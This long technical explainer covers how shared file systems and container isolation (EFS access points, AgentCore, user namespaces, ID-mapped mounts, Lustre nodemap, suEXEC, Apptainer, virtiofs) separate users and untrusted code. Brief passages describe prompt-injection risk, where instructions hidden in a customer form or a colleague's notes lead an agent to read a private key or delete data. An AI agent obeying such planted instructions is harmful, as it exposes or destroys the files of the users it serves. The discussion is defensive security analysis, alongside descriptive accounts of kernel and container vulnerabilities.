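Access points separate users only if they have different ones. Suppose the university gives its whole department one access point with UID 5000. As with all-squash, everyone's files then have the same owner, so Bob can read Alice's private key and delete her files. To restore separation, the administrator could give each person an access point with a different UID and a common group for the project folder. The university would then also have to manage a role and a policy for each person.

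### File services for agents

AWS has extended this design to AI agents. In April 2026 it launched S3 Files, which presents data in its S3 storage service as an ordinary file system. S3 Files is built on EFS, and its intended users include collaborating agents (AWS, *Launching S3 Files, making S3 buckets accessible as file systems*). The following month, AWS announced that customers could attach S3 Files and EFS access points to AgentCore Runtime, a service that runs agents (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports bring-your-own file system*, 2026).

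AgentCore runs each session in its own small virtual machine and mounts the access point there. According to AWS's *File system configurations for AgentCore Runtime*, all file operations through the access point use the access point's UID and group ID, and the permission to mount comes from a role that belongs to the agent's deployment. The agent's code therefore does not choose the identity it uses to access files. If Alice and Bob use the same deployed agent, their processes run in separate virtual machines but reach the shared files under the same role and UID, so the file server treats them as one user.

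Giving each person a separate access point does not work well within one deployment. AgentCore allows at most two EFS and two S3 Files access points per deployment and mounts all of them into every session. An operator who needs the file server to distinguish Alice from Bob has to deploy the agent separately for each.

AgentCore also offers each session private storage that other sessions cannot access. AWS introduced this feature as a preview in March 2026. Inside the session, the system records permission bits but does not enforce them, because the agent is the only user of its virtual machine. The separation between sessions replaces the UID check. This storage suits scratch work, but Alice and Bob cannot use it to share a project folder. AWS deletes the data after 14 days without use or when the operator updates the agent.

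Sharing can weaken file permissions. AWS's *Orchestrating multi-agent AI architectures with Amazon S3 Files* describes five agents that process customer forms for a financial company. Each agent reads the previous one's output from a shared folder and writes its results to the next folder. Three agents share an access point with UID 1000. The other two mount the file system directly as root, and the folders' permission bits let every user read and write.

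In this setup, the permissions do not restrict an agent to its own stage. The agent that writes the final summary could change the compliance results it summarises, and a misleading instruction in a customer's form could affect more than the agent that reads it first. AWS argues that one identity is enough because all five agents work on the same data, and it suggests separate access points with non-overlapping folders for stronger isolation. But each agent has to read the previous agent's folder, so non-overlapping folders would break the pipeline. Giving each agent its own UID, with permission to write its output and only read its input, would fit the pipeline better. The two agents that mount the file system as root would have to use access points too.

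### Requests the user did not intend

Both approaches prevent guest code from claiming someone else's UID, but neither gives the server information about why a program made a request. If Bob's notes lead Alice's agent to open her private key, a Kerberos workstation uses her valid ticket, and the server sends the key, encrypted in transit if the export uses krb5p. EFS receives the request through the correct access point, assigns it the correct UID, and also returns the key.

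An agent with its own identity could have fewer permissions than Alice, so the server could refuse it the key. But the agent would still need write access to the project folder to do its work. If it followed an instruction in Bob's notes to delete last month's data, the server would authenticate the agent, find the request authorised, and carry it out.

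## User namespaces and ID-mapped mounts in containers

An EFS access point replaces the user ID in a request with one that an administrator chose. Linux can do something similar on a single machine with a *user namespace*, which gives a group of processes its own user IDs and maps each one to a different ID on the host. A program can then be root inside a container and an unprivileged user outside it.

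Suppose Alice runs her plotting program in a container on a Linux machine. Without a user namespace, root in the container is also UID 0 on the host. Container systems take away many of root's powers, but this does not change the identity of the process (Kubernetes, 2026). If the process breaks out through a kernel bug or a badly chosen mount, it is root on the host.

### The mapping rule

A map consists of three numbers: the first ID in the container, the first ID on the host, and how many IDs the map covers. For any container ID in that range:

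host ID = host start + container ID − container start

With a map of 65,536 IDs that starts at 0 in the container and at 100000 on the host, the rule gives:

| ID in the container | Calculation | ID on the host |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 100000 + 0 − 0 | 100000 |
| 1000 | 100000 + 1000 − 0 | 101000 |
| 65535 | 100000 + 65535 − 0 | 165535 |

The kernel converts a host ID to a container ID by subtracting the start of the host range and adding the start of the container range. The Linux kernel documentation's *Idmappings* calls an ID outside the range *unmapped*. When a file's owner is unmapped, programs in the container see a placeholder called the overflow ID, usually 65534. Group IDs have their own map, which works the same way.

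The kernel checks permissions with host-side IDs. If the plotting program becomes root in the container and then escapes, the kernel treats it as UID 100000, which owns nothing important on the host. Its capabilities also apply only inside the namespace. Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* gives the example of the capability to load kernel modules, which has no effect in such a container.

This works only if nobody else on the host uses IDs 100000 to 165535. Administrators therefore reserve *subordinate ID ranges* for each user in two system files, one for user IDs and one for group IDs. If Alice has IDs 100000 to 165535 and Bob has 165536 to 231071, code that escapes from Alice's container runs under an ID that matches neither Bob's account nor anything in his containers.

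### Files that appear to have no owner

Suppose the container also mounts Alice's home directory, where her files belong to host ID 1001. That ID is outside the mapped range of 100000 to 165535, so inside the container the files appear to belong to user 65534.

The plotting program can run as UID 1001 in the container, but the kernel treats it as host UID 101001 and doesn't let it read the private key. Container root can't read the key either, because it can ignore permission bits only on files whose owner and group are both mapped into the container. Switching to user 65534 inside the container doesn't help, because that number is only a placeholder for owners that aren't mapped there.

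Alice may want this protection for her key, but it also stops the program from saving a plot in her home directory. If she let everyone write to a folder there, the program could save the plot, but the file would belong to host ID 101001, and she could not edit it from outside the container without further changes.

An administrator could change the owner of every file to 101001. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this has "grave implications" because the change is permanent and affects everyone who uses the files. Alice's ordinary programs would lose access, and a second container with a different map still couldn't use the files. According to the Kubernetes project, its early support for user namespaces changed ownership file by file, which made containers with large volumes very slow to start.

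### One read and one new file

An *ID-mapped mount* translates file ownership for anyone who uses that mount, without changing the owners stored on disk. *Idmapped Mounts* (Brauner, 2025), written by the feature's developer, describes this as changing ownership per mount. Linux has supported ID-mapped mounts since version 5.12, released in 2021.

Suppose the administrator mounts Alice's home directory in the container and attaches a copy of the container's map to the mount. The container's map now translates the program's ID, and the mount's map translates the owners of files. When the plotting program, running as container user 1001, reads the private key, three things happen:

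1. The container's map gives the program the host ID 100000 + 1001 − 0 = 101001.
2. The kernel reads the owner, 1001, from the disk. The mount's map turns this into 101001 as well.
3. The two numbers match, so the kernel applies the owner's permission bits and allows the read. If the program asks who owns the file, the kernel reverses the container's map and reports 1001.

When the program creates a plot, the mount's map works in the other direction:

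1. The container's map again gives the program the host ID 101001.
2. The kernel reverses the mount's map: 101001 − 100000 + 0 = 1001.
3. The kernel writes 1001 to the disk as the owner, so the plot belongs to Alice outside the container too.

Bob's container can mount the project folder at the same time, using a map that starts at 165536. Both containers then see the correct owners, and the disk still records 1001 for Alice and 1002 for Bob.

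Guest code cannot use ID-mapped mounts to give itself access. According to Linux man-pages' *mount_setattr* (2025), creating one requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the namespace where the file system was first mounted, normally the host's. Nobody can change the map once it is attached.

Some checks by Linux security modules, which apply their own rules in addition to the permission bits, still lack the file's translated owner. When a container uses OverlayFS, a layered file system, the modules receive the file but not the mount's ID map, so they cannot check ownership the way the rest of the kernel does. *[PATCH 0/2] lsm*, which De Meyer (2026) sent to kernel developers in August, would pass the map to them.

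### How much the mount's map should cover

The map in the example covers IDs 0 to 65535, which include root, Alice and Bob. Suppose the administrator uses it to mount the project folder, and guest code becomes root in Alice's container. Container root can then ignore the permission bits on Bob's files, because the container's map includes their owner. Files that container root creates belong to UID 0 on disk. As on an NFS export without root squash, container root could leave a set-user-ID program in the folder that runs as root for anyone who starts it from the host. The user namespace still protects files outside the mount, but it gives Bob's files inside the mount little protection.

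A narrower map avoids this. The Linux kernel documentation describes mapping a single ID for someone who carries a home directory between two computers and has user ID 1000 on one and 1125 on the other. An administrator could likewise map only Alice's ID, 1001, in the project folder. Bob's files would then appear to belong to user 65534, and container root could not override their permissions. The group map would need an entry for the project's group, or the plotting program would lose the access Alice has as a member.

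Even a perfect ID map does not protect Alice's private key from a program that runs as her in a container where her home directory is mounted. The remedy is to mount only the data the program needs.

### Rootless containers and NFS home directories

A *rootless container* is one that a user starts without root privileges on the host. Podman, a popular tool for this, normally maps container root to the user's own host ID and the other container IDs to the user's subordinate range. For Alice, container root is host ID 1001 and container user 1 is host ID 100000, so container user 60 is host ID 100000 + 60 − 1 = 100059.

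This arrangement needs no ID-mapped mount for Alice's own files, because they appear to belong to root inside the container. It also gives guest code running as container root all her permissions on any of her files in the container.

The arrangement breaks down when her home directory is on an NFS server, because Podman stores container images there and most images contain files with several owners. Red Hat illustrates the problem with a web server whose package assigns some of its files to user 60. In Alice's case, the installation would go as follows:

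1. The installer, running as container root, asks to give a file to container user 60.
2. The workstation's kernel translates the two IDs to 1001 and 100059. Both belong to Alice's container, so the kernel has no objection.
3. The kernel sends the request to the NFS server with these host IDs.
4. The server sees an ordinary user, 1001, trying to give a file to user 100059, and refuses.

On a local disk, the workstation's kernel would make the final decision. NFS provides no way to indicate to the server that a request comes from a user namespace, or that Alice's container includes ID 100059. Kerberos wouldn't help, because it would only prove that the request comes from Alice, who isn't allowed to transfer ownership of files to another user.

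Podman's manual still lists home directories on NFS as a shortcoming, along with those on parallel file systems such as GPFS, which many computing clusters use. Red Hat suggests that Alice either keep her images on a local disk or store them in one large file that contains its own file system. In the second case, the workstation's kernel manages file ownership, and the server receives only changes to the large file. Mounting an NFS folder as a data volume usually works, because a file that container root creates belongs to Alice on the server.

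The map also restricts what guest code can do under AUTH_SYS. If the code becomes root in Alice's container and switches to container user 1002, her workstation sends host ID 101001, not Bob's ID. Root on the workstation itself could send 1002. The restriction applies only to requests that go through the workstation's kernel, so an administrator must still stop the container from contacting the file server directly.

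Subordinate ID ranges, like user IDs, need to be coordinated across machines. If Alice's and Bob's workstations assign them the same range, starting at 100000, an AUTH_SYS server cannot tell their containers apart within that range. Some central account systems, such as FreeIPA, can assign the ranges, but many cannot, according to the Podman project.

### Which network file systems support ID-mapped mounts

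An ID-mapped mount works only if the file system supports it. CephFS, which has had support since Linux 6.7, is the only network file system listed in the Linux man-pages as of October 2025. According to the Kubernetes documentation, last updated in February 2026, the Linux NFS client does not support ID-mapped mounts yet. This also rules out Amazon EFS, which clients mount over NFS.

SMB, the file-sharing protocol common on Windows networks, is also missing from the list, but this is weaker evidence because the list is incomplete. It omits FUSE, which lets ordinary programs provide file systems, including some that reach storage over a network. FUSE gained the necessary support in Linux 6.12 (Larabel, 2024, *FUSE Adding IDMAPPED Mounts Support In Linux 6.12*). The first file system to use it was virtiofs, which shares a host folder with a virtual machine.

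NFS support for ID-mapped mounts would not automatically solve Podman's problem. A client can translate the user and group IDs it sends, but the server still controls who may change a file's owner.

Containers also cannot mount NFS for themselves. In *[PATCH] vfs*, Layton (2026) explains that allowing this would let a container connect to any server, including a malicious one. His organisation had instead used a trusted program on the host, which checked that the server was approved before mounting it for the container. A kernel change broke this method, and in January 2026 he proposed a patch to restore it. A maintainer accepted the patch in February, but it was not included in Linux 7.0, and on 9 June Layton was still asking for it to be included. The patch would not add ID-mapped mounts to NFS.

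### User namespaces in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers across many machines, in groups called *pods*. According to the project, its support for user namespaces became stable in version 1.36, in April 2026, ten years after the first proposal. Every cluster with that version has the feature switched on, but it applies only to pods configured to use it.

Kubernetes assigns each pod with a user namespace a range of 65,536 host IDs that no other pod on the machine shares. The ranges start above 65535 because a host's own users and files normally have lower IDs. Kubernetes uses ID-mapped mounts for the pod's storage, so every file system in the pod must support them. NFS does not, so an operator whose shared data is on NFS has to either move the data to another file system or run the pods that use it without user namespaces.

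The Kubernetes documentation says that several vulnerabilities rated high or critical "were not exploitable" with user namespaces active. The project's pages name three:

- **CVE-2021-25741** could let a pod read arbitrary files on the host. User namespaces reduce the damage, because the pod's IDs do not match the owners of the host's files. A file that everyone may read would remain exposed.
- **CVE-2024-21626** was a flaw in runc, the program that many container systems use to start containers. Kubernetes (2025) links to a demonstration in which user namespaces mitigate it.
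- **CVE-2022-0492** was a flaw in the kernel's control groups. The same page links to a similar demonstration.

Project members made the demonstrations themselves. But the runc developers also recommended user namespaces for all containers after three more escapes from runc became public in November 2025, according to the newsletter DevOpsCube.

The evidence covers damage to the host, but not to shared volumes. Kubernetes mounts volumes with a mapping that preserves the container's IDs, so a pod sees and writes the same file owners as it would without a user namespace. Container root therefore acts as UID 0 on the volume. Kubernetes nevertheless relaxes its security rules for these pods and lets them run as root even where a policy would otherwise forbid it. According to the documentation, this is safe because container root never corresponds to a privileged user on the host. Pods that share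 a volume should still run as non-root users.

### Should ordinary users be able to create namespaces?

On a standard Linux kernel, any user can create a user namespace and become root inside it. Rootless containers depend on this, and web browsers use it to sandbox web pages. Loutfi (2023), in *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10*, says that unprivileged user namespaces can replace many set-user-ID programs. These programs often run as root, so a bug in one can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Podman still needs a small privileged helper to set up an ID map that includes a subordinate range, but the container runs without host privileges.

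The drawback is that root in a user namespace can use parts of the kernel that were previously open only to real root, and developers wrote much of that code for trusted callers. Every user can now try to exploit bugs in it, even if the user namespace code itself has none. Loutfi cites a Google report in which 44 per cent of the exploits needed unprivileged user namespaces. Those exploits came from a programme that paid researchers to attack the Linux kernel, so the figure does not measure how often real attackers use the feature.

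Supporters of the feature point to its track record. A reply in the Linux Containers forum thread *Are unprivileged containers really safe?* says that Ubuntu had shipped the feature to millions of users for more than seven years, with some early bugs but no such problems "in quite a while". In a 2024 exchange on the Linux kernel mailing list, however, a developer who had questioned whether the complaints were out of date agreed that the feature "undoubtedly" exposes more code to unprivileged users, and disputed only how much this matters.

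Distributions have settled the question differently:

| Distribution | Approach to unprivileged user namespaces |
|---|---|
| Debian | A switch that turns them off for the whole system |
| Ubuntu, since 23.10 | The same switch, plus rules for individual applications |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux | No restriction, as of 2025 |

The entry for Red Hat comes from the security company DEVCORE (2025). Debian's switch comes from patches that kernel maintainers had rejected, according to a second-hand account on a mailing list archived by Openwall (2024). Ubuntu regards the switch as an emergency measure because turning namespaces off breaks desktop environments and container tools.

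Ubuntu uses AppArmor, a security module that restricts what each program may do, to control how applications use user namespaces. Programs with a suitable profile can create user namespaces and use them fully. According to a message quoted by Johansen (2024), a program without a profile gets a default one that denies it capabilities inside the namespace. The Launchpad bug report *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions break various applications* describes legitimate programs that stopped working because of these restrictions, and Ubuntu's developers had to write profiles for them.

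In 2025 the security company Qualys published three ways around Ubuntu's AppArmor restriction on user namespaces. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* replied that these were not vulnerabilities, since they gave an attacker no more access than most distributions allow by default. It conceded that a program could get around the rules by starting a permitted application that can run arbitrary code, and that a standard installation included one. But an attacker who takes over a properly confined application cannot use this method, and Ubuntu argues that imperfect protection is better than none.

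In March 2026, Qualys reported nine flaws in AppArmor itself, which it named CrackArmor and described as confused-deputy flaws. According to Chofield, in *Qualys details nine CrackArmor flaws in AppArmor that enable root escalation*, they let an unprivileged user bypass the namespace restriction and become root on the host. Ubuntu's earlier reply does not cover these flaws, because they give an attacker far more than an ordinary user namespace would.

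Kubernetes sets up user namespaces with root privileges, so an operator can use them for pods and still stop ordinary users from creating their own. Capabilities granted inside the pods remain a risk. The Kubernetes project presents it as an advantage that operators can grant containers capabilities such as network administration without giving them those powers over the host. But each capability also exposes more kernel code to the container, and iximiuz Labs, a training site for container technology, warns that user namespaces may therefore increase the attack surface.

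Neither policy helps if guest code can exploit the kernel without special privileges. The ID map is data the kernel consults, so an attacker who controls the kernel can ignore it. One such flaw, Dirty Frag, gave local users root on all major distributions, according to an announcement LWN carried in 2026. Edera's *User Namespaces Are Not a Security Boundary* argues against relying on namespaces to separate customers who do not trust each other, mainly because those customers still share a kernel. Edera sells stronger isolation, but the objection holds regardless. Guest code that may attack the kernel needs its own kernel.

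## Privileged launchers on web hosts and research clusters

User namespaces let ordinary users start containers without root privileges. If an administrator has turned them off, or if the untrusted code has to run as another user on the host, a privileged program must launch it. A *wrapper* is a small trusted program that checks a request, sets the untrusted program's identity and limits, and then starts it. Shared web servers use wrappers to run customers' scripts, many research clusters to start containers, and some sandboxes for coding agents to launch commands.

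### Five steps, and what can go wrong at each

A wrapper usually gets its privileges from the set-user-ID (*setuid*) bit, which makes it run as the user who owns its file. If root owns the file, the wrapper runs as root no matter who starts it. The caller still chooses the wrapper's arguments, environment and starting directory, so a mistake in the wrapper's code can let the caller act as root.

A well-designed wrapper does five things:

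1. It checks the caller. Without this check, any program on the machine, including guest code, could use the wrapper to switch users.
2. It checks the target, meaning both the requested identity and the program to start. A wrapper that accepts UID 0, or a program file that strangers can edit, lets the caller run code of its own choosing as someone else.
3. It cleans the environment, the list of named settings that a program inherits from the one that started it. Some settings determine where a program looks for commands or which extra code it loads. A caller who controls them can change what a program does even though its file passed every check.
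4. It changes identity for good. Linux keeps a *saved* UID for each process, and the process can switch back to it. If the saved UID is still 0, guest code can become root again. The wrapper must also set the groups before the UID, because it cannot change them after giving up root, and it must stop if either change fails.
5. It starts the program. If someone can replace the file between the check and the start, the wrapper starts a program it never checked. Files that the wrapper leaves open are another danger, because the kernel checked permissions when the wrapper opened them and will not check again.

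### suEXEC on a shared web server

Suppose a hosting company keeps Alice's and Bob's websites on one server running the Apache web server. Visitors can trigger scripts that produce pages, and one of these is Alice's plotting program. By default, Apache runs every script under Apache's own UID, so Bob's scripts can read whatever Alice's can, such as her database password.

Apache's optional wrapper, suEXEC, runs each customer's scripts under that customer's UID. Apache passes it the name of the script and the user and group IDs to use. Apache HTTP Server's *suEXEC Support* lists 20 steps, and suEXEC logs the failure and exits if any of them fails. Most of them fall into six groups:

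| What suEXEC checks or does | What this prevents |
|---|---|
| The caller is the user that Apache runs as, and the number of arguments is right | Other users' programs switching identity through suEXEC |
| The target user and group exist, are not root, and have IDs no lower than a set minimum, by default 100 | Scripts running as root or as a system account |
| The path has no leading slash or step up to a parent directory, and leads into the web space | Running programs from elsewhere on the server |
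| Only the owner can write to the script and its directory | Bob replacing Alice's script, before or after the check |
| The script belongs to the target user and group, and has no setuid or set-group-ID bit | Running Bob's file as Alice, or changing identity a second time |
| The environment contains a fixed command path and only approved settings | Inherited settings changing what the script does |

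suEXEC changes identity at step 11, before it examines the directory and the script. It therefore makes those checks with Alice's permissions, and a bug in them is less dangerous than it would be in code running as root. The order also helps if the websites are on an NFS server with root squash, where root might not be able to see the files at all.

The documentation lists cleaning the environment as step 19, just before the script starts. It also warns that a library call made before suEXEC has checked its caller might contain an exploitable bug, and advises administrators to set the wrapper's file permissions so that only Apache's group can run it. The kernel then blocks everyone else from running it before any of suEXEC's code executes.

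The design limits an attacker who takes over Apache fairly well. The attacker can call suEXEC with Alice's UID, 1001, but suEXEC will start only scripts that Alice owns in her web space. To run other code as her, the attacker needs a bug in one of those scripts.

suEXEC protects Bob from Alice's plotting program better than it protects Alice. Under Apache's UID, the program could read only what Apache could. As UID 1001, it can read her private key, if she keeps one on the server, and change every page of her site. If the program exploits a kernel bug to become root, it can reach all customers' files. Apache's developers leave suEXEC out of the default installation and advise people who are unfamiliar with setuid root programs not to consider it.

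### Root on a compute node

A research cluster has many compute nodes, the machines that run users' jobs. They usually share a parallel file system, which spreads files over several servers for speed. Lustre is a common example. Gouge (2015), in *Integrating Lustre with User Security Administration*, explains that users log in to the nodes and never to Lustre's servers. When a job requests a file, the node sends its UID and group ID to a metadata server, which checks the permissions. This is a client-stated identity, as in NFS with AUTH_SYS. According to a talk hosted by OpenSFS (2012), an organisation that supports Lustre, "The file system servers must trust the clients."

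Root on one compute node can therefore read Bob's files by switching to UID 1002, as root on an NFS client can. *Minimizing Privilege for Building HPC Containers* (Priedhorsky and Randles, 2021) says that computing centres have long given users only unprivileged accounts because of shared file systems and their Unix permissions. Cloud providers can give customers root more freely because they typically put each one in a virtual machine without a shared file system.

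Lustre's *nodemap* feature limits the damage by sorting clients into groups, normally by network address. The servers then translate the IDs that each group's clients send. An administrator can list the translations one by one, or use an option in version 2.17 that adds a fixed number to every ID. In an example from *Lustre Nodemap Update* (Vef and Buisson, 2025), client IDs 0 to 49,999 become 100,000 to 149,999, so Alice's UID, 1001, would become 101001 on the servers. Lustre refuses offset ranges that overlap another group's.

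Lustre maps IDs without a translation to an anonymous user, or denies them access if the administrator prefers. A nodemap can also confine its clients to particular subdirectories and make some of them read-only. An example from LUG (2026), a meeting of Lustre users, gives a tenant its own subnet, subdirectory and range of 100,000 IDs.

Suppose the university adds 100,000 to IDs from the physics nodes and 200,000 to those from the biology nodes. Guest code that is root on a physics node and switches to UID 1002 becomes 101002 on the servers. The code can read Bob's files if he is a physicist, because they belong to 101002, but they are safe if he is a biologist, because they then belong to 201002. Nodemap separates groups of machines from each other, but it doesn't separate people who use the same group. The OpenSFS talk had described the same limit, saying that no scheme could "protect a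 client from itself".

The protection also depends on the servers assigning each client to the right group. *Changing nodemap membership paradigms* (Buisson, 2025) gives two ways to make a client's address trustworthy. One is to keep users from becoming root on the clients, which doesn't help once guest code has become root. The other is to make clients authenticate with Kerberos or with a key shared within each group. A physics node using a biology address then fails to authenticate because its key doesn't match.

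A shared key proves only which group a machine belongs to. Users need no key of their own under this scheme, whereas Kerberos requires credentials from each user as well as each node (Buisson, 2023, *Lustre Kerberos Update*). In September 2025, Buisson presented a version of nodemap that identifies clients by their key alone, so it needs no address lists. He said it was unfinished and did not yet support Kerberos.

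Two settings deliberately weaken nodemap. *Admin* leaves root as root, and *trusted* accepts all other IDs as the client sends them. Both must be on for Lustre's own servers. According to the Lustre Wiki, clients that belong to no group are placed in a default group, whose users all become anonymous unless an administrator changes this. In a February 2026 message to the lustre-discuss mailing list, one administrator described turning *trusted* on for the default group and leaving *admin* off. This configuration, like root squash on NFS, does not stop root on an ordinary client from switching to another user's UID.

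Lustre 2.17 also introduces temporary nodemaps for uses such as a single compute job. By default, they can only reduce what the permanent group allows. A cluster could use one to restrict the nodes running Alice's job to her project folder, so that root on those nodes could not reach the rest of the file system. Vef and Buisson recommend using external software to set up these maps on every server, because Lustre does not distribute them itself.

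### Three types of container

Researchers want containers so that they can bring their own software to a cluster. Setting one up means giving the job a different tree of files, which once required root. Priedhorsky and Randles divide containers into three types, according to whether they have a user namespace and who creates it:

- Type I has no user namespace. A privileged program sets up the container, and root inside it is root on the host.
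- Type II has a user namespace that a privileged helper sets up. The container can use many IDs, and its root user normally corresponds to an unprivileged user on the host.
- Type III has a user namespace that the user creates without privileges. It contains one UID and one group ID, which are aliases for the user's own.

Three container launchers built for clusters differ in how much they do with elevated privileges. Shifter and Singularity date from a time when many clusters lacked user namespaces. Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which most of these clusters run, did not fully support them until October 2018. Singularity's main open-source version is now called Apptainer. Charliecloud, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, has been Type III since its first release.

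| Starter | Type | Privileged steps that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Shifter | I | Setting up the container |
| Singularity or Apptainer with its setuid program | I, or II on request | Mounting the image; setting up ID maps |
| Apptainer without its setuid program | III, or II on request | None, or an outside helper for ID maps |
| Charliecloud | III | None |

The container type matters because the node sends host IDs to Lustre. Root in a Type III container is still UID 1001 on the host, so the plotting program cannot make the node send Bob's UID without first exploiting the kernel. A Type I starter must drop root before it starts the program, and a mistake in that step exposes the whole file system.

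Type II depends on a helper to allow only safe ID maps. If an administrator mistakenly includes Bob's UID, 1002, in Alice's range, she can become Bob inside her container and open his files on the host. The helper can also have bugs. For example, a folder's permissions may shut out the group *students* but admit everyone else. Alice is in the group, so the kernel applies the group's permission bits and refuses her access. If she can drop that group inside a container, the kernel applies the bits for everyone else and lets her in. Priedhorsky and Randles cite a vulnerability in the standard helper for group IDs that allowed this.

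### Building images without root

Priedhorsky and Randles focused mainly on building images on a cluster, which is harder than running them because software installers are written to run as root and give files to several owners. They tried to install OpenSSH, a common login tool, in basic Type III containers based on the Linux distributions CentOS 7 and Debian 10. Both attempts failed. The CentOS installer could not change a file's owner, and the Debian installer could not switch to the less privileged account it uses for downloads.

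Charliecloud works around this with a program called *fakeroot*, which intercepts such requests and reports success without carrying them out. It records each faked change so that later queries return consistent results. With fakeroot added automatically, both installations succeeded from unmodified build instructions. Los Alamos used the same method to build and test images for a production application in ordinary jobs on compute nodes.

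For Type II, the researchers described rootless Podman on Astra, a supercomputer with Arm processors. Images for Intel-compatible machines did not run there, so users had to build their own. They built a complete set of compilers, libraries and test programs on a login node, which Priedhorsky and Randles believe was the first time unprivileged users had built standard-format containers directly on a supercomputer. The images had to be on local disk because Podman had trouble with NFS and similar shared storage.

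Podman preserves the different file owners in an image but requires the privileged helper. Charliecloud avoids the helper, but gives every file the same owner and, at the time, had to repeat all the build steps after each change. Priedhorsky and Randles, who disclose that they work on Charliecloud, recommend choosing according to whether preserving file ownership is worth the helper's security risk. Their experiments show that unprivileged builds are practical, but did not include attacks on either system.

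### CVE-2023-30549: mounting a user's image as root

Singularity's setuid program existed partly for speed. A container may hold very many small files, and looking them up can overload a cluster's metadata server. Singularity packs them into one image file that contains its own file system. The compute node mounts the image and does the lookups itself, so the shared storage only has to serve reads from one large file. Dykstra (2024), in *Apptainer Without Setuid*, credits this design with much of Singularity's early popularity.

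The kernel normally lets only root mount such a file system, so the setuid program made the request. But the image belonged to the user, who could fill it with any bytes and change them while it was mounted. Dykstra, an Apptainer developer at the physics laboratory Fermilab, reports that Linux kernel developers consider this inherently unsafe. The kernel's file system code cannot guard against every change to data it did not write. Apptainer blocked the most obvious attack by making the kernel ignore setuid bits inside the image, but this did not protect against bugs in the file system code.

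In April 2023 the Apptainer project published CVE-2023-30549, a vulnerability in the setuid versions of Apptainer and Singularity. The project's GitHub advisory, *Unpatched extfs vulnerabilities are exploitable through suid-mode Apptainer* (2023), links it to an older bug in ext4, a standard Linux file system, that made the kernel use memory it had already released. Linux distributors had rated bugs of this kind low or moderate because they assumed ordinary users could not write a mounted file system's raw data. Some supported systems therefore never received a fix.

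The setuid program broke that assumption for everyone with an account on the cluster. The advisory says that such a bug can crash the machine and that a skilled attacker can usually use one to gain root access, though it does not describe a working attack that gains root. Apptainer (2023) responded with version 1.1.8, in which the setuid program no longer mounts ext3 images by default, which the kernel also handles with its ext4 code. Users can still open these images through an ordinary program that reads the file system without privileges.

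The change broke some existing setups, and maintainers argued about it on the mailing list of EPEL, a collection of extra software for Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL). In an exchange with Dykstra (2023), Carl George objected that RHEL 8 and 9 already had the fix for the ext4 bug, so the change would inconvenience their users without benefit. David Trudgian, who works on SingularityCE, a separate version of Singularity, argued that if the ext4 bug could give an attacker root, it deserved a higher rating as a kernel bug. He reasoned that distributors would then presumably fix it, and Apptainer would not need an incompatible change. SingularityCE's developers left kernel mounts on by default, and Nilesh (2023), a Debian maintainer, reported that they blamed the kernel.

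George's objection became much weaker within weeks. At the end of May, the Apptainer project added that researchers kept finding similar ext4 bugs and that most never received a CVE number. EGI SVG's *HIGH risk Apptainer /Singularity setuid-root installations vulnerability* (2023), an advisory from a European research computing group, then extended its urgent warning to current systems, including Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 and 9. Trudgian had a reasonable point about the rating. But as Dykstra (2023) told George, "The security vulnerability is the feature itself," so a different rating would have led to a fix for one bug and left users able to exploit the next.

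EPEL's committee had already approved the update, unanimously for EPEL 7 and by four votes to two with one abstention for EPEL 8 and 9. The committee said that the security argument had not decided the second vote. Members were more concerned about the problems of keeping older versions of Apptainer in EPEL. They also warned that they would remove Apptainer if it made another incompatible change.

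### Apptainer without setuid

Apptainer had begun to move away from setuid before the vulnerability became public. Version 1.1.0, released in September 2022, made the setuid program an optional extra instead of part of the main package, according to the slides for *Apptainer Without Setuid* (2023), a talk at the physics computing conference CHEP. The default version creates a user namespace and mounts images through FUSE, so an ordinary process interprets the image. A malformed image may still crash or take over that process, but the process has only the user's permissions.

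The obvious objection to FUSE was speed. Dykstra tested a particle physics program that opens a very large number of small files. The basic FUSE program for reading images took more than six times as long as the kernel, and a lower-level version took a little over twice as long. After the developers patched the lower-level version to use several processor cores at once, it took nearly the same time as the kernel. He ran these first tests on one 16-core machine, so they are weak evidence about other workloads.

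Without the setuid program, administrators also lose some control over which images users may run, because a user can install a private copy of Apptainer and choose different settings. This weakens rules about approved software, but it does not give the user access to anyone else's files.

A more serious objection is that user namespaces expose kernel code with a worse security record than the setuid program. Dykstra acknowledges that more announced vulnerabilities are exploitable through namespaces than were found in Apptainer and its predecessor combined. He attributes this to the greater scrutiny the kernel receives, which is plausible but hard to verify. Even if he is right, administrators still have to apply urgent updates. Rootless Containers' *Apptainer/Singularity* (2023) lists unwillingness to enable unprivileged user namespaces as one reason to keep the setuid version.

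Apptainer's default installation still has no setuid program. Apptainer's *User Namespaces & Fakeroot* recommends enabling unprivileged user namespaces but disabling network namespaces where possible, because almost all recent kernel exploits that used unprivileged user namespaces also needed network namespaces. Apptainer rarely needs network namespaces, but other container tools and some system services do, and Linux cannot disable them only for unprivileged users.

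On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, Apptainer works without setuid if root installs it as a package with a suitable AppArmor profile. A user's private copy works only if an administrator turns off Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces for the whole machine.

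## Virtual machines with a shared folder: virtiofs and Kata Containers

With user namespaces and container launchers, untrusted code still runs on the host's kernel, where a single bug can remove the separation between users. A virtual machine gives the code its own kernel. But if Alice's plotting program needs data from a folder on the host, a program there has to fetch it. On Linux that program is often *virtiofsd*, the server for *virtio-fs* (or virtiofs), a file system for sharing host folders with virtual machines.

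### One request from guest to host

Suppose Alice runs the plotting program in a virtual machine on her Linux computer and shares the project folder with it. When the program opens a data file, four things happen:

1. The guest kernel looks up the path, finds that it leads into the virtio-fs mount, and compares the program's user ID with the file's owner and permission bits.
2. The guest kernel places a request in a queue that belongs to the virtio-fs device, a simulated piece of hardware. The request follows the FUSE protocol.
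3. On the host, virtiofsd takes the request from the queue and makes the corresponding system call.
4. The host's kernel carries out the call with virtiofsd's privileges, and virtiofsd returns the result through the queue.

Only the guest kernel checks whether a guest user may open a file. The host kernel receives the request from virtiofsd, which normally runs as root and can ignore permission bits. Hajnoczi's security guide for virtiofsd, written for the original C version, compares this to a local disk, where the machine using the disk enforces the permissions.

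Kata Containers is a project that runs containers inside small virtual machines. According to an announcement on its mailing list, the design lets guests read file contents directly from the host's in-memory cache, which makes sharing fast. Two virtual machines that map the same file into memory therefore see each other's changes.

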